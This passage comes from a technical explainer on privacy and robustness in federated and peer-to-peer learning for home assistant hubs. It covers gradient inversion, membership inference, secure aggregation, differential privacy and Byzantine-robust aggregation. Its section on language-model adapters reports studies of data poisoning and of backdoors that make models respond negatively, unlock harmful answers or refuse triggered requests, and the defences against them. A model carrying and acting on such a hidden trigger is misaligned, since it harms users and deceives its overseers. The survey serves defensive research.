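The learner reached 31.3% accuracy over all 100 classes, even though one in six of its labels was wrong. An agent that learned alone with a correct label for every image reached 29.2%. Tarale and colleagues hypothesize that the errors help by exposing the learner early to similar classes that it will meet later, but the gap is only about two points. The safer conclusion is that peers can replace a human labeller with little loss of accuracy, at least in this setting. Both agents had low accuracy because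 they could learn from each new image only once and in a fixed order of classes. With the same single pass over shuffled images, accuracy was 36.7%.

The learner asked for less help as its confidence in each new task grew, so traffic fell over time. This is an advantage over gossip averaging, in which devices keep sending weights whether or not they have learned anything new. But the peers' replies became less accurate as the number of agents increased, because a larger group contains more agents that are confidently wrong. A network of twelve hubs on one street might work without a way to choose which peers to ask, but a city-wide network would need one.

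PEEPLL's queries can also expose private data, because a peer can't label an image without receiving it. For its neighbours to identify a strange noise in the night, the hub at number 8 must send them a recording from the baby's room.

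## What other parties can learn from a device's updates

Federated and peer-to-peer learning keep raw records on the device but send out updates that the device calculates from them. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, said in its 2025 TechDispatch on federated learning that the method reduces how much personal data organisations share, but warned that attackers may still extract some personal data from the updates. How much they can extract depends on the model, how many examples went into the update and who can see it.

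### How an update gives away its data

The leak is easiest to see in logistic regression, one of the simplest models that can learn a yes-or-no answer. Suppose the hub at number 3 learns to predict whether the nurse wants the heating on. Its input x is a list of three numbers: the hour, the bedroom temperature and how many people are at home. With weights w and a constant b, the model estimates the probability of "yes" as

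p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

The right answer y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. For a single example, the gradient of the usual loss has two parts:

∂F/∂w = (p − y) x

∂F/∂b = p − y

The gradient for the weights is the input multiplied by p − y, and the gradient for b is p − y, so anyone who divides the first by the second gets the input back. Suppose it is two in the afternoon, the bedroom is at 17 degrees, one person is at home, and the model gives a 30% chance that she wants heating. She turns it on, so p − y = −0.7. The hub's gradient is (−9.8, −11.9, −0.7) for the weights and −0.7 for b, and division gives 14, 17 and 1. The minus sign also shows that she turned the heating on, because p − y can be negative only if y is 1. The input can still be recovered if the hub sends the changes in the weights and b instead of the gradient, because the step size multiplies both parts and cancels.

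With several examples in one update, the gradient is an average and this division no longer works. Attackers then turn to gradient inversion, which also works on neural networks. They start with a random guess at the data, calculate the gradient that the guess would have produced, and keep adjusting the guess to shrink the distance

‖g(guess) − g(observed)‖²

To reconstruct a device's training examples, other parties need the weights the device started from as well as its update. Examples are easiest to reconstruct when the batch is small. *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning* (2025) points out that the published attacks assume a device with no privacy protection, so their results show what a device leaks without such protection.

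In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to find out whether the device trained on it. Models usually make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on, so a simple attack guesses that the record was in the training data if the model's uncertainty is below a threshold. Membership alone can be sensitive information. For example, if a model was trained only on data from one clinic's patients, finding out that a person's record was in the training data reveals that they went to that clinic.

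### Does removing the server help?

In plain federated learning, the server sees every user's updates. Advocates of peer-to-peer learning often argue that removing the server must therefore improve privacy. Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022) found that most of these advocates had offered no evidence, and tested the claim in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*. They trained the same image classifier by gossip averaging and by federated averaging, with the same photographs split evenly at random among the users. Most of their networks had 32 or 36 users. The basic attacker followed the rules and knew nothing about the network beyond its own neighbours.

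Membership inference worked better against peer-to-peer users than against federated users until the peer-to-peer models had nearly converged. A federated user receives only an average over all users, whereas a peer receives each neighbour's own model, in which that neighbour's data still counts for more than anyone else's. In a chain of five users, the fifth user's update has a weight of 1/54 by the time it reaches the first.

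Adding links makes the models blend faster, which reduces this leak but creates another. An attacker linked to all of a victim's neighbours can calculate the model the victim started the round with. The attacker can then subtract that model from what the victim sends to get the gradient, which can be inverted, and so knows as much about the victim as a federated server would. An attacker who breaks the rules can also send an update that cancels out the other neighbours' contributions and replaces the victim's model with weights designed to memorise data. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that peer-to-peer learning is at best as private as federated learning, and can match it only by giving up its practical advantages.

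This conclusion depends on whom the user distrusts. Removing an honest server makes every neighbour a possible spy, but replacing a dishonest one with a sparse network at least limits each spy to a few victims. Pasquini and colleagues answer that open networks let attackers choose their neighbours, so a determined attacker can link to everyone. They accept that users who connect only to people they trust avoid this problem. That may not help much on the street, where the nurse might mind her neighbours knowing her shifts more than she minds a manufacturer knowing them.

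The main reply was *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024). In their version of peer-to-peer learning, devices exchange auxiliary variables instead of averaging their models. These variables start at random values and gradually force the models to agree. An attacker can work out how a device's gradient changed between rounds, and the sum of the gradients over a connected group of honest devices, but the random values hide the gradient itself. The researchers proved that this leaks no more than federated learning with a server that sees every gradient. For logistic regression with one example it leaks just as much, because the change in the gradient, like the gradient itself, is a scaled copy of the input. For neural networks, the images they reconstructed were consistently worse than in the federated case.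 This advantage shrank as more devices colluded, and disappeared when only one honest device remained. *Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning* (2024) also found peer-to-peer learning generally more private, particularly where no server is fully trustworthy.

These two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Pasquini and colleagues studied averaging, which most peer-to-peer systems use, and included attackers who break the protocol's rules. The reply studied a different algorithm and considered only attackers who listen without interfering. Neither paper found that removing the server is enough to keep data private.

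### Data from several houses away

A device's direct neighbours are not the only ones who can learn from it. In the ring of four hubs described earlier, number 3 has no link to number 8. Numbers 3 and 5 both start at 17, and after one round of averaging number 5 sends 18.33. The hub at number 3 knows that this is the average of its own starting value, number 5's and number 8's, so it can calculate

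3 × 18.33 − 17 − 17 = 21

It has learned number 8's exact setting without ever exchanging a message with that house.

El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet (2024) turned this into a general attack in *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning*. Every message an attacker receives is an equation in which the other users' values are the unknowns. The attacker collects equations over many rounds and solves for as many unknowns as possible. An attacker who knows the network and its mixing weights can tell in advance which users are exposed. In a Facebook friendship network of 148 people, users with more links could generally recover the values of a larger share of the others (correlation 0.94).

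Training is harder to attack than plain averaging, because each round's new gradients add more unknowns. El Mrini and colleagues reduced the number of unknowns by treating each device's gradient as nearly constant. They arranged 31 devices in a line, put the attacker at one end and gave each of the others one image. With logistic regression on small colour photographs, the attacker recovered informative images from up to 28 steps away. With a small neural network on handwritten digits, the reconstructions were accurate up to 26 steps away.

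The conditions favoured the attacker, which knew the whole network and the mixing weights. Each device had only one example. In the photograph experiments, the attack began when the model had almost finished training, so that gradients were stable. The digit experiment used a learning rate of one millionth, which keeps the gradients from changing much between rounds. It would be much harder to recover data from a hub that trains on hundreds of varied records with larger steps. Still, the experiment shows that distance in the network does not by itself protect a device.

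### Hiding updates in a sum

Secure aggregation lets devices reveal the sum of their updates without revealing any single one. In the simplest scheme, each pair of devices agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts. Suppose devices 3, 8 and 11 want to add up their temperatures of 17, 21 and 17. Devices 3 and 8 agree on 40, devices 8 and 11 on 25, and devices 3 and 11 on 12. If the lower-numbered device in each pair adds and the other subtracts, they report 69, 6 and −20. The secret numbers cancel when the reports are added, giving the correct total of 55.

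| House | Own value | Masks | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number 3 | 17 | + 40 + 12 | 69 |
| Number 8 | 21 | − 40 + 25 | 6 |
| Number 11 | 17 | − 25 − 12 | −20 |
| Sum | 55 | 0 | 55 |

Each message looks like noise, but the masks cancel when the messages are added, so the total is correct. If a device goes offline halfway through, its masks stay in the sum, and the others need further rounds of messages to remove them. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) reports that the need for devices to stay online through several rounds has limited the use of secure aggregation. The masks also hide a malicious update from anyone who would want to reject it.

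The sum can still reveal an individual device's update. Pasquini and colleagues describe an attacker who controls two devices, arranges for them to receive sums that differ only in the victim's update, and subtracts one sum from the other to recover it. *Topology-Based Reconstruction Prevention for Decentralised Learning* (Dekker, Erkin and Conti, 2023) showed that attackers can succeed without arranging the sums. In random groups of 18 users, three who pooled the sums they had received recovered at least one neighbour's value 11% of the time, after about nine sums each.

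Dekker and colleagues also found that removing short loops from the network helps protect users' values. If the shortest loop has 2k links, fewer than k colluding users can never recover a value exactly, and in a network with no loops, no number of them can. Removing short loops slows agreement, especially in sparse networks, and the guarantee assumes that attackers have no outside knowledge. El Mrini and colleagues argue that their attack would still work on a line of houses, which has no loops, even with secure aggregation. They use the averaging rule to connect the values in one round with those in the next, whereas Dekker and colleagues treat a changed value as a new unknown.

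The mixing weights don't have to be public either. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When Topology Betrays Privacy*, recovered hidden weights with lattice reduction, a tool that cryptographers use to break codes. In networks of ten devices, six of them colluding, the attackers' list of candidates contained all the correct weights in 98% of trials. The list averaged about 1,500 candidates, and the attackers needed some knowledge of the network to narrow it down. In one test on short social media posts, attackers using the correct weights recovered one post word for word and others in garbled form. Between 60% and 80% of the devices colluded in the tests, and exact recovery of updates worked only in the first round of training. Seven or more of the twelve households are unlikely to collude, but a manufacturer that built seven of the hubs and could read what they receive would have the same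 information as seven colluding households.

Changing the links between devices every round is not a reliable defence. El Mrini and colleagues note that an attacker who keeps changing neighbours may reach more victims directly, and Pasquini and colleagues' gradient attack needs only two consecutive rounds as the victim's neighbour. Someone would also have to enforce a safe network shape, and a coordinator with that power could put itself in the best position to spy.

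### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from a result, whatever else they know. It requires the procedure M that produces the result to include some randomness. Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, give the standard definition. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set of outcomes S,

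P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data may change the probability of any outcome, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Suppose an attacker thinks the nurse's records are equally likely to show night shifts or day shifts. Ignoring δ, a result with ε = 0.1 can raise the attacker's confidence in either answer to at most 52.5%. The limit is 73% with ε = 1 and 99.3% with ε = 5, so ε = 5 guarantees almost no protection.

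Adding noise to protect privacy makes the results less accurate. Suppose the hubs want to count how many houses are empty at night. One household can change the count by at most 1, so random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε is enough. If a trusted party adds up the true answers and adds noise once, the typical error at ε = 1 is 1.4 houses, however many houses there are. Without a trusted party, every hub must add that much noise to its own answer. The typical error then grows to 141 for a town of 10,000 houses, which is tolerable, and to 4.9 for a street of twelve, which makes the count useless.

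Secure aggregation is a compromise in which each device adds a small share of the noise and only the noisy total is visible. Pasquini and colleagues observe that this favours federated learning, because a device with four neighbours must add a much larger share than one among thousands. El Mrini and colleagues cite newer proofs that mixing updates through a network can strengthen the privacy guarantee against some attackers. However, Dekker and colleagues caution that the method behind some of this work scales badly when users collude.

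A privacy guarantee also weakens as a device keeps sending updates. In the simplest accounting, the ε values of successive results add up, so a hub that sends an update every night at ε = 0.1 reaches 36.5 in a year. Better accounting lowers the total, but it still grows. Some guarantees cover only single records instead of everything a user holds, as Dekker and colleagues note of several peer-to-peer schemes. This is little help to a nurse whose shifts appear in hundreds of records.

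Deployed systems can reach low values of ε for simple statistics. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) announced Google's system for learning how people use AI features on their phones. The system protects each user at ε = 1 when it discovers topic labels, according to slides from a 2026 conference of USENIX, a computing association.

### Protected hardware

*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) explains that, until recently, designers had to either add too much noise on every device or trust the server. Google avoids this choice by using the sealed server hardware described earlier, known as trusted execution environments or enclaves. In the training system that Daly and colleagues describe, a phone checks a public log for a policy that lists the programs allowed to use its data, then ties its encrypted upload to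 that policy. A key service, running in its own enclaves, releases the decryption key only to the listed programs. Outsiders can read those programs and check that they add the promised noise. Under Google's older system, phone owners could not verify what the server did with their updates.

Collecting the data first also reduces the noise that training needs. The old system had to use whichever phones were available, so one phone could contribute up to eight times in 5,000 rounds of training an English keyboard model, sometimes only 561 rounds apart. The new system can plan the schedule in advance, so each phone contributes at most three times, with at least 1,822 rounds in between. It needs only a little over half as much noise for the same privacy guarantee.

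Google tested the resulting model on groups of 3.5 million devices. People typed as fast as with the previous model and corrected its suggestions about as often, while the privacy budget fell from 0.641 to 0.215 on the scale Google uses. With δ at one in a million, a standard conversion turns these figures into ε values of about 6.6 and 3.7. That is an improvement, but 3.7 is still a loose guarantee. In the worst case, it would let an attacker go from 50% to about 97% confidence, though actual attackers would probably learn far less.

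Enclaves can leak information through side channels, which are things an insider can observe without breaking the encryption. Bell-Clark and colleagues at Google looked for side channels in the company's platform. In one example, the server was counting which apps people used on which phones. An insider could add fake users so that only the target's contribution was unknown. The encrypted message between two servers was then 190 bytes long if the target's entry matched an existing category and 217 bytes if it started a new one. Google now adds random padding to these messages. The researchers also designed a defence against a second attack, which relies on watching how much memory the enclave uses. They list message timing and three patterns of memory activity as open problems.

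Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep finding such weaknesses. The analytics system they announced in May 2026 therefore runs secure aggregation inside the enclave, so even someone who broke into the enclave would not find individual data. Each phone sends a single message, and small committees of phones help decrypt only the noisy total. Android's SafetyCore, a service that helps phones detect unwanted content, is to use the system to measure how well its classifiers work. This second layer of protection suits sums, but the training system lacks it because its programs must decrypt people's actual data to learn from it.

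Android also isolates data on the phone itself. Its Private Compute Core runs features such as live captions and suggested replies in a separate part of the operating system with no direct internet access. This protects the data from other apps, but the owner still has to trust the operating system.

If outsiders can verify what an enclave runs, the privacy argument for training on the device becomes much weaker. Apple, Google and Meta already use similar protected servers to run language models for features that phones can't handle alone. For a model that many people share, the evidence for enclaves is better than the evidence for gossip between neighbours. Enclaves need less noise, outsiders can check them, and Google has tested the approach on millions of phones. However, users must trust the chip makers and accept that encrypted copies of their data leave the device, and Google has so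 far trained only small models this way. When an adapter trains on one household's records and neither it nor its updates leave the hub, nobody outside can read those updates, so privacy is a much stronger argument for isolated learning than for peer-to-peer learning.

### Conversations and stolen devices

None of these defences covers what an agent says while it works. Suppose the assistant at number 11 asks the other assistants when somebody will be at home, so that it can arrange a shared grocery delivery. Number 3's assistant turns down every morning slot and accepts five o'clock, four days in a row. The other households can now guess when the nurse sleeps, although her hub has sent no update. Encryption can't prevent this, because the people who shouldn't know are the ones receiving the messages. Adding noise can't either, because a delivery time shifted by random hours is useless.

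Sharing only the necessary details helps. To arrange a delivery, an assistant can say that someone is "not available" without adding "asleep after a night shift". An assistant with an experience memory has to make this distinction repeatedly, because it shouldn't repeat the notes that help it answer well. A curious peer can also ask several harmless questions and combine the answers, much as Dekker and colleagues' attackers combined sums. Requests for help, such as PEEPLL's queries, can be as revealing as answers. Anyone who can watch the street's network traffic can see when a hub is busy or quiet, even without reading the messages.

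A thief who takes the hub may get everything stored on it. Encrypted storage protects a device that is switched off, but a hub runs all day with its keys in memory. The notes are in plain language. The adapter is harder to read, but it was trained on only one family's data, so a membership test that correctly identifies a record as training data also reveals that the record came from that family.

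Malware can do more damage than theft, because the owner may not notice it and the hub keeps receiving messages. In federated learning, an intruder on one hub sees that household's data and the shared model. In peer-to-peer learning, the intruder also receives the neighbours' updates and can try all the attacks above on them, so each household's privacy depends partly on how well its neighbours maintain their hubs. Gori and Melacci's ban on stored records would leave a thief or intruder little to read except the weights, but weights trained on a single household's data can still reveal some of its private information.

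## Device failures and false updates

Soltoggio and colleagues expect a collective of learning agents to survive the loss of some members. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) notes that a server is a single point of failure, which is a related reason to train without one. Whether decentralisation removes that weakness depends on how devices fail. A device can stop or send false updates, or a fault in something all the devices share can disable them together.

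### Devices that stop

In federated learning, losing a few devices hardly matters, because the server averages whatever updates arrive. If the server stops, nobody can combine updates until it returns, although each device can keep using its last model. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) points out that the operator can avoid this by running several synchronised copies of the server. Peer-to-peer learning is therefore not the only remedy for a fragile server.

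In a peer-to-peer network, the effect of losing a device depends on the network's shape. The table shows what happens to twelve hubs when one or two of them stop.

| Shape of the network | One hub stops | Two hubs stop |
|---|---|---|
| Every hub has a link to every other | The rest stay connected | The rest stay connected |
| Ring | The rest form a chain | The network splits for 54 of the 66 possible pairs |
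| Two fully linked groups of six, with one link between them | It splits if either hub on the joining link stops | It splits for 21 of the 66 pairs |
| Star, with one hub in the centre | It splits into eleven isolated hubs if the centre stops | It splits for 11 of the 66 pairs |

After a split, each part keeps learning and settles on its own average. The hubs may not notice, because a failed neighbour looks the same as one that is offline for the evening. A failure can also slow agreement without splitting the network. On the ring of twelve, one failure leaves a chain of eleven, and the number of rounds needed to reduce the slowest-fading disagreement to 1% rises from 50 to about 170.

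When a hub fails, anything it has learned but not yet shared is also lost. If the assistant at number 8 has spent a fortnight learning to run a heat pump and fails before anybody asks about it, the assistants on the street have to learn this again from scratch. The family's private adapter is lost too unless someone backed it up, so the household may not recover fully even if the collective does.

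### One false update

Researchers call a device Byzantine if it may send anything. The term covers devices with broken sensors or software bugs as well as those controlled by attackers, but the proofs assume the worst case, in which the Byzantine devices have access to everybody's data and the averaging rule, and coordinate with each other. In a peer-to-peer network, they can also send a different message to each neighbour. An attacker can poison the shared model by feeding false examples to an honest device, or by taking over a device and sending false updates from it.

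Suppose ten devices each send one number. Nine report 1 and one reports 101. The mean is

(9 × 1 + 101) / 10 = 11

and the median, the middle value, is 1. The attacker could also have picked a different result. To make the mean 50, it would send 10 × 50 − 9 = 491. Blanchard and colleagues proved that this works against any weighted average that gives every device some weight: a single Byzantine device that knows the other updates can set the result to whatever it likes. Federated averaging and gossip averaging both have this weakness.

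### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two replacements for the mean. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the values that the devices sent for each weight. The trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the values at each end and averages the rest. This share must be at least as large as the share of Byzantine devices. With a share of 10%, the trimmed mean drops the 101 and one of the 1s in the example, and the other eight values average 1. Both rules fail once half the devices are Byzantine, because the middle value may then be false.

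Suppose m devices hold n examples each and a share α of the devices is Byzantine. The error of the trimmed mean is then roughly in proportion to

α/√n + 1/√(nm)

and the median adds a term of 1/n. Yin and colleagues proved that no rule can do substantially better than this formula on a standard class of problems. With 100 devices, 100 examples on each and α at 10%, both terms are 0.01. With 10,000 devices the second term falls to 0.001, but the first stays at 0.01. A bigger population does not dilute a constant share of false updates, though more data on each device does.

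These results assume that every honest device draws its data from the same distribution. When the distributions differ, a median can discard what honest devices have learned. If three honest devices send the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median of every weight is 0 and the model learns nothing. The problem is worse for large models. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) shows that, under weaker assumptions about the data, the error of both rules can exceed the best achievable error by a factor of √d, where d is the number of weights. For an adapter with 16.8 million weights, that factor is about 4,100. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents a rule that limits the error much more tightly and still runs fast enough for large neural networks.

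Krum, by Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole updates instead of single weights. (Krum was a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire.) The server has n updates, of which at most f are Byzantine. For each update V_i, it measures the distance to all the others, keeps only the n − f − 2 nearest, and adds up their squared distances:

s(i) = Σ ‖V_i − V_j‖²

The server then uses only the update with the lowest score. In the example, with f = 1, each device that reported 1 has seven neighbours at distance zero and scores 0. The device that reported 101 scores 7 × 100² = 70,000.

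When Krum scores an update, it ignores the updates farthest from it, because otherwise two attackers could work together to get a false update chosen. Suppose eight devices report 1 and an attacker reports 1,001. A second attacker reports 112.1, the average of those nine values. That number has the smallest total squared distance to all the others, so a rule that counted every distance would choose it. Krum, with f = 2, counts only the distances to the six nearest values and chooses 1.

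Krum can tolerate f Byzantine devices out of n only if 2f + 2 < n, so at most three out of ten. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a small change that raises the limit to just under half of the devices. Krum also requires honest updates to be close together compared with the length of the true gradient, which is a harder condition to meet. With ten devices and one attacker, the honest updates' typical distance from the gradient must be less than about a fifth of the gradient's length. The gradient shrinks as training approaches a good model, so the guarantee stops holding near the end of training.

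Attackers have adapted to all of these rules. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that modern attacks produce updates that look statistically ordinary but still bias the result.

### Clipped gossip and the shape of the network

The rules above suit a server that sees every update. In peer-to-peer learning, a hub sees only what its neighbours send. He and colleagues therefore have each device use its own model as the reference. Device i takes the difference between a neighbour's model and its own, shortens the difference to a maximum length τ if it is longer, and then averages:

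θ_i ← Σ_j G_ij (θ_i + clip(θ_j − θ_i, τ))

Suppose a hub holds 17 and its two neighbours send 18 and 101. With equal weights, plain averaging gives 45.3. If τ is 2, the hub counts the 101 as 19 and the average is 18. The false value still pulls the hub up, but by no more than two thirds of a degree in each round.

The number of attackers matters less here than the links they have. One Byzantine device with heavily weighted links to everybody can do more harm than a hundred with hardly any links. The error that remains after training with clipped gossip is in proportion to

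δ ζ² / γ²

where δ is the largest total weight that Byzantine neighbours have at any honest device, ζ² measures how much the honest devices' gradients differ, and γ is the spectral gap of the network that remains without the attackers. The honest devices must still form one connected network, and if it is too sparse for the attackers' weight, the theory guarantees nothing.

No other rule can avoid this problem completely. Suppose the six odd-numbered houses are all linked to each other, as are the six even-numbered houses, and one link crosses the street. An attacker's device has one link to each side. Residents of the odd houses all want 17 degrees. In one case, residents of the even houses also want 17, and the attacker pretends to speak for six more households that want 21. In the other, residents of the even houses want 21, and the attacker pretends to speak for six more households that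 want 17. The odd houses receive the same messages in both cases: one group wants 17 and another wants 21. The right average is 17 in the first and 19 in the second, so any rule must be at least one degree wrong in one of them. He and colleagues used this argument to prove that a single attacker with two links can defeat every method in a badly connected network.

Clipped gossip is also hard to use in practice. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) argues that the method violates the basic assumption that nobody knows which devices are honest. In *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) likewise found that it relies on information devices can't obtain, and they designed a rule that doesn't. They also extended a known limit on how many devices can be Byzantine, one third in a fully connected network, to sparse networks. Their practical guarantee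 covers two Byzantine hubs out of twelve if every hub is linked to every other, but none if the twelve hubs form a ring.

| Rule | What it does | Byzantine share it tolerates | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages everything | None | All devices are honest |
| Median | Takes the middle value of each weight | Under half | Honest devices have similar data |
| Trimmed mean | Drops both ends, averages the rest | Up to the share dropped at each end, always under half | As for the median, and a known limit on attackers |
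| Krum | Picks the update closest to its nearest neighbours | Fewer than (n − 2)/2 devices | Honest updates lie close together, and f is known |
| Clipped gossip | Limits how far each neighbour can pull | Depends on link weights and network shape | Honest devices stay connected, and τ is well chosen |

All these limits fail if one attacker can pose as a thousand devices. He et al. treat such fake identities as a separate problem, for which truly decentralised solutions sometimes need a blockchain or proof that each participant is a real person. A central authority could register devices more simply, but the network would then depend on it.

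### Unusual households look like attackers

In the example of ten devices, the report of 101 may be correct, perhaps because it came from the only house with a heat pump. The average, 11, would then be the right result, and the median, 1, would be wrong. The server receives the same ten numbers whether that report is correct or false, so no rule for combining them can give the right result in both cases.

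Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, turned this into a limit on every algorithm. They describe non-identical data with two numbers, G and B. G limits how much the honest devices' gradients still differ at the best shared model, and B limits how fast the differences grow away from it:

average of ‖∇F_i − ∇F‖² ≤ G² + B² ‖∇F‖²

Here F_i is the loss on honest device i and F is the average loss over the honest devices. Allouah and colleagues constructed two scenarios that produce the same updates but have different honest devices and different best models. From these they proved that an algorithm can guarantee a useful result only if the Byzantine share f/n is below 1/(2 + B²). Even then, its error in the worst case is at least

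(1/8μ) · f / (n − (2 + B²) f) · G²

where μ describes how sharply the loss curves. If B is 0, the limit on the Byzantine share is the familiar half. If B is 1, it is a third. For twelve hubs with B = 1, the middle fraction is 1/9 with one Byzantine hub and 1 with three, so three attackers raise the floor ninefold. With four, there is no guarantee at all. More training cannot lower this floor, because it comes from real differences between households.

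The floor can also affect some people more than others. In the earlier ring of four hubs, a median of 17 degrees would protect the street from a broken hub at number 8 that reported 21, but it would also ignore the baby's family, which really does want 21. Hubs could instead test each incoming model on their own records and reject the ones that do badly. One such method works only when the data is identical across devices, according to He and colleagues. A model from the Welsh-speaking house may do badly at number 3 even though nothing is wrong with it.

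### Tests on language-model adapters

Recent experiments have tested these defences on adapters for language models. Most of these experiments concern backdoors, which make a model do what the attacker wants when its input contains a hidden trigger. The model behaves normally otherwise, so ordinary accuracy tests rarely reveal the backdoor.

In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for three models of about seven billion parameters across ten devices, up to four of them malicious. The malicious updates resembled one another because they served the same goal, while the honest updates varied with each device's data, so filters that look for outliers did badly. In tests where a backdoor made a Llama model respond negatively, five attacks succeeded 44 to 92% of the time with plain averaging, 49 to 88% with a filter called FLAME, and 53 to 94% with another called FreqFed.

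FedGraph instead looks for suspiciously similar updates. It connects any two devices whose updates point in nearly the same direction, describes each device by its position in the resulting graph, and drops the devices that don't fit the largest cluster. This stopped all five attacks in the Llama test. According to the abstract, attack success rates were consistently below 10%, but the rate was 21% in one test of a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers. FedGraph also depends on attackers behaving alike, so an attacker who knows the rule might evade it by varying the malicious updates.

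Honest devices can also introduce a backdoor if their training data is poisoned. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, spread poisoned examples among the data of ten honest devices, as could happen if their owners used the same contaminated public dataset. When 10% of the training data was poisoned, the backdoor worked in 93% to nearly 100% of tests. At 2%, it still worked in more than 70%, and accuracy on normal questions barely fell. The defenses Krum and FreqFed kept the backdoor's success rate near zero while fewer than half the devices had poisoned data, but failed once most devices had it.

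FreqFed thus worked against a minority of poisoned updates in one study but not in the other, probably because the data differed. Zhao, Hu and Liu gave all devices similar data, so the clean updates resembled one another and the poisoned ones stood out. In the FedGraph tests, the poisoned updates did not stand out. The studies also used different attacks, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the theory about non-identical data.

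Peer-to-peer networks can spread a backdoor through honest devices. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) connected 16 devices, each with three neighbours, and made one of them an attacker. Its backdoor was meant to make models refuse any request that contained a trigger. The honest devices never trained on a poisoned example, but they averaged the attacker's adapter into their own and passed the result on. The backdoor had almost no visible effect for the first 12 of the 24 rounds, but by the end of training it worked on the attacker's neighbours 48 to 63% of the time on average, depending on the model and dataset. In one setting, the worst-affected honest device refused 78% of the time, compared with 5% when there was no attacker.

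The defence, CHORUS, tests how adapters behave. Each device prompts the adapters it receives to see how readily they copy a refusal, and checks whether they have memorised one. Devices that received the same adapter share their findings and vote on part of the evidence. CHORUS caught every poisoned adapter in the main tests, rejected at most 4.7% of honest ones and cut the attack success rate to 2.2% or less. A modified version of an existing filter rejected more than a third of the honest adapters and missed up to a quarter of the poisoned ones.

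These are the best results so far for peer-to-peer adapters, but they cover only backdoors that cause refusals. CHORUS also requires most of each device's neighbours to be honest, and it makes a run take three to four times as long. The longer runs would be a problem on phones, where training an adapter already uses a lot of battery.

### Inspecting updates that nobody may see

Privacy protection conflicts with all these defences. Secure aggregation hides each update inside a sum, but Krum and the median need the individual updates. With the ten numbers above, the server would see only the total of 110, which could equally come from ten honest devices that each reported 11. CHORUS instead weakens privacy, because it lets every neighbour query an adapter at length, and a curious neighbour could use the answers to find out which records the adapter was trained on.

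As a compromise, each device can prove something about its update without revealing the update. In *RoFL* (2021), devices attach a cryptographic proof that their update is no longer than a set limit. If the limit in the example is 2, the attacker can report at most 2 and the mean is at most 1.1. But *ByzSFL* (2025) warns that size limits may not be enough against sophisticated attacks, since a poisoned update can have an ordinary length. *EIFFeL* (2021) notes that RoFL aborts if it finds an invalid update, so one bad device can halt a round.

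EIFFeL supports any kind of check and removes the updates that fail, but every device must share encoded pieces of its update with all the others. According to *Armadillo* (2025), the data each device sends grows with the square of the number of devices, so doubling the number of devices quadruples the data. In ACORN, a newer family of protocols, each device communicates with only a small group. These methods make simple checks practical, but none offers a practical way to show how a language model will behave when given a trigger.

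People also need to trust whoever filters the updates. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), the aggregator publishes proofs that it compared the updates, excluded those below a similarity threshold and averaged the rest correctly. The proofs don't reveal the updates or how many the aggregator rejected, which also stops attackers from learning how close they came to the threshold. The sealed server hardware described earlier could filter individual updates without showing them to the operator, but this would bring back a central server.

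Adding noise for differential privacy creates a similar conflict, because noise scatters the honest updates and makes false ones harder to detect. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, describe an established three-way trade-off between resisting Byzantine devices, adding noise on each device and fitting the training data well. They prove that the trade-off doesn't always extend to generalisation error, the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. Adding more noise widens this gap when there is little noise, but narrows it when there is already a lot. A model with a narrow gap can still perform badly on both kinds of data.

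### Devices that fail together

Robust rules depend on most devices working properly. If a shared fault affects nearly all of them, the median is wrong too, and a filter may reject the one hub that still works because it missed the faulty update.

Suppose each of twelve hubs fails independently on one night in a hundred. The chance that all twelve fail on a given night is 10⁻²⁴. If they also share an update service that disables every hub on one night in a thousand, that chance rises to about 10⁻³. The average number of failed hubs per night rises only from 0.12 to about 0.13, so the shared risk would be hard to detect from records of ordinary failures.

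Decentralised learning leaves several such shared components in place.

| Shared component | Why the agents need it | What a fault could do |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Adapters and masks work only on the model they were made for | Give every agent the same blind spot or backdoor |
| Operating system | It controls memory, background work and permission to train | Stop learning, or the whole device, on every hub of that type |
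| Update channel | It delivers repairs and new models | Deliver a bad file everywhere within minutes |
| Discovery and identity service | Agents must find one another and check who they are talking to | Leave working agents unable to connect, or admit false ones |

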